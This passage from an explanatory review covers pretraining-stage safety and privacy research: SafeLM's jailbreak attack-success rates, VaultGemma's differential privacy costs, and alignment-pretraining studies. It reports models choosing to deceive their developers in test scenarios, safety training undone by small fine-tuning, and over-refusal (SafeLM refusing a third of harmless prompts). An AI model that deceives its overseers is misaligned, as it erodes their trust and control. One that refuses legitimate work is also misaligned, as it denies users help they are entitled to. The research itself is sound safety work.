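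The difference reappeared after one more round of training, on harmless school mathematics problems. Attack success was 38.8% for the ordinary model and 8.4% for SafeLM. The next table shows attack success after the mathematics training as the changes are added one at a time. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general ability, where the study reports one.

| Pretraining text | Attack success | General ability |
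|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals | 25.1% | |
| With moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With warning tags | about 8% | |

Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They also write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their results it lowered attack success by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals, 10.2 for rewriting and about 12 for the tags. These contributions might have been different if the researchers had added the parts in a different order.

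The tags had much less effect when they were first introduced during instruction training, with attack success of about 30% after the mathematics problems. This is some of the study's best evidence for starting early, because it compares the same tags at two stages.

General ability hardly changed, but a model this small scores so close to chance on some of the tests that its scores could not fall much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, scores ranged from 27.1% to 28.8%, and guessing would give 25%.

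The evidence on refusals of harmless requests is mixed. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in their introduction but find none in their results. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, later found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models. When they applied their own instruction training to SafeLM, the rate fell to 17.3%, but the model complied with more harmful requests. Some of SafeLM's safety may therefore come from refusing too much.

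### Private training from the first step

Developers have a stronger reason to start at pretraining when the goal is privacy. Companies often use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), warns that this can give a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the pretraining text, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them.

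Google pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, using the method of Abadi and colleagues, which clips gradients and adds noise to them, at every step. The pretraining data was a collection of 13 trillion tokens, mostly in English. The privacy budget ε is at most 2, and δ is about one in nine billion.

The privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may be part of a report or several unrelated web pages. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the simplest accounting gives an ε of 14. This offers almost no protection, because it caps the passage's influence only at a factor of about 1.2 million.

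*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally repeat a fact that appears in many. Someone whose address appears on a hundred pages is therefore not well protected, unlike someone whose address appears once. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's text together where developers can tell which text belongs to whom, which they often can't with web pages.

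### Batch size, noise and compute

The noise is a bigger problem in a large model because every parameter receives some. The main remedy is a very large batch, since the program divides the noise by the number of examples. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, and before this division the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping bound. Over a billion parameters, the divided noise forms a random vector about 4% as long as the longest possible average gradient. With the same noise and a batch of 1,024, it would be 19 times as long as that gradient.

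Large batches use up computing power that could have gone into a larger model. To find the best balance, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They then fitted a scaling law, a rule that predicts the loss of a training run before anyone pays for it. Theirs uses the number of parameters, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. The compute for a run is roughly

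6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per sequence × steps

With 10²² arithmetic operations of training compute, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, and the best ordinary one about 10 billion. A developer training a private model should therefore use a much smaller model and much larger batches. Google also shortened VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens, which left more compute for larger batches. In 100,000 training steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the collection. That is around 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 usually recommended for ordinary models.

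More compute also stops helping at some point. McKenna and colleagues found little or no benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations when training with data from 100 million people and an ε of 1. To benefit from more compute, a developer needs more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. The researchers estimate that the best private training of a billion-parameter model could require text from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

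These predictions come from small models that fill in missing words, whereas VaultGemma predicts the next word. Google adapted the method for VaultGemma, whose final loss was within 1% of the predicted value.

### What privacy cost VaultGemma

To test for memorisation, Google gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. The test detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model but not in VaultGemma. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee does not depend on this test, but a comparison with an ordinary model of equal ability would have been useful, because a weaker model may memorise less anyway.

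The loss of ability is large:

| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On HellaSwag, it scores clearly lower than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the training text and design of the older Gemma 2 family. A non-private model otherwise trained in the same way on the same text would have shown how much privacy reduced performance.

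Trivia suffers most, probably because many trivia answers appear in only a few places in the training data. Clipping and noise keep a model from learning rare facts about chemistry as well as rare facts about people. The model may then make up what it didn't learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of models' writing. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 51.9%.

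### Whether early choices survive later training

The case for addressing safety during pretraining rests partly on evidence that safety training done afterward is shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews this evidence, including a finding that fine-tuning on as few as 10 adversarial examples can undo such training. This doesn't prove that earlier intervention goes deeper, and direct tests have had mixed results.

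In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some models, about 1% of the pretraining text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to deceive its developers. Adding the documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The share also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no documents, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. After identical further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on the documents.

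But introducing the invented documents early made little difference. After further training, models that had trained on them throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining. The second group used less than a tenth as many tokens from these documents.

Minder and colleagues found that whether starting early helps depends on the property. They inserted short comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained some models on these comments from the start and others on the same comments only in the final stage. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the early models chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late ones. The advantage was only about 4 points in a smaller experiment, so it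 may grow with scale. But the late models resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early ones.

Further training on chemistry lessons then made all the models less safe. On one set of harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and an early start gave no clear protection. By contrast, the model of Maini and colleagues stayed fairly safe after mathematics training. This may be because their pretraining text included actual refusals and they tested the model with SafeBeam still active.

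Minder and colleagues also found that mixing only 3,000 of the original safety examples into 60,000 chemistry examples brought the attack success rate back to about 2%. A company that does all its own fine-tuning can do the same, so it has less need for safety in pretraining. The case for pretraining is stronger for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't make other people include safety examples when they retrain it.

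Later training can also leave early lessons unused. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) taught models a set of rules late in pretraining, then trained them further on only some of those rules. The models did not strongly apply the others. The early lessons also had significantly less influence when reinforcement learning replaced training on examples. Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues tested.

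Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when Safety Pretraining's interventions started. They added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never, and trained the models only on safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the 20% start was best after mathematics training. With SafeBeam, the 0% start was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. Models that started later also trained on less safety text in total, but more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

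A developer can wait until late in pretraining to add safety measures and still get much of the benefit, but can't delay private training in the same way, because any text the model sees before private training begins has no protection.

### The cost of a mistake

A mistake in pretraining may mean starting again, whereas a lender that chooses the wrong fairness threshold can correct it in seconds. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 AI chips, equivalent to more than two years on a single chip, and leading models are far larger. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 chips, and would have to repeat the run if it later decided that ε should be 1 or that the privacy guarantee should cover whole documents.

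The expense also weakens the evidence, because Tice and colleagues could not afford to train each model several times and so don't know how much their results would vary by chance. Their models with added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on ability tests. The documents may have caused the whole drop, or part of it may be chance.

Safety objectives are easier to revise than privacy guarantees, because later training can change a model's behaviour. But if a developer changes 600 billion tokens of text using one classifier's harm ratings, the classifier's mistakes also shape the training data. If it rates frank medical advice as harmful, the model may learn to refuse to give such advice or never learn the material properly. To add the material back, the developer has to notice that it is missing and then train the model further.

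The evidence is inconsistent on whether training only on safe text reduces a model's knowledge. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had seen rewritten harmful text from the start. Maini and colleagues made nearly the same comparison and found no such loss, with scores of 34.6% for safe text alone and 33.0% with rewritten documents added. In both studies, safe text alone produced the least safe models, so a developer who filters heavily may lose knowledge without gaining safety.

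Filtering can still help when it targets a narrower subject. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from one model's pretraining text, and the model's share of bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples without removing anything lowered the share to 9%, and they didn't have to decide which documents to remove.
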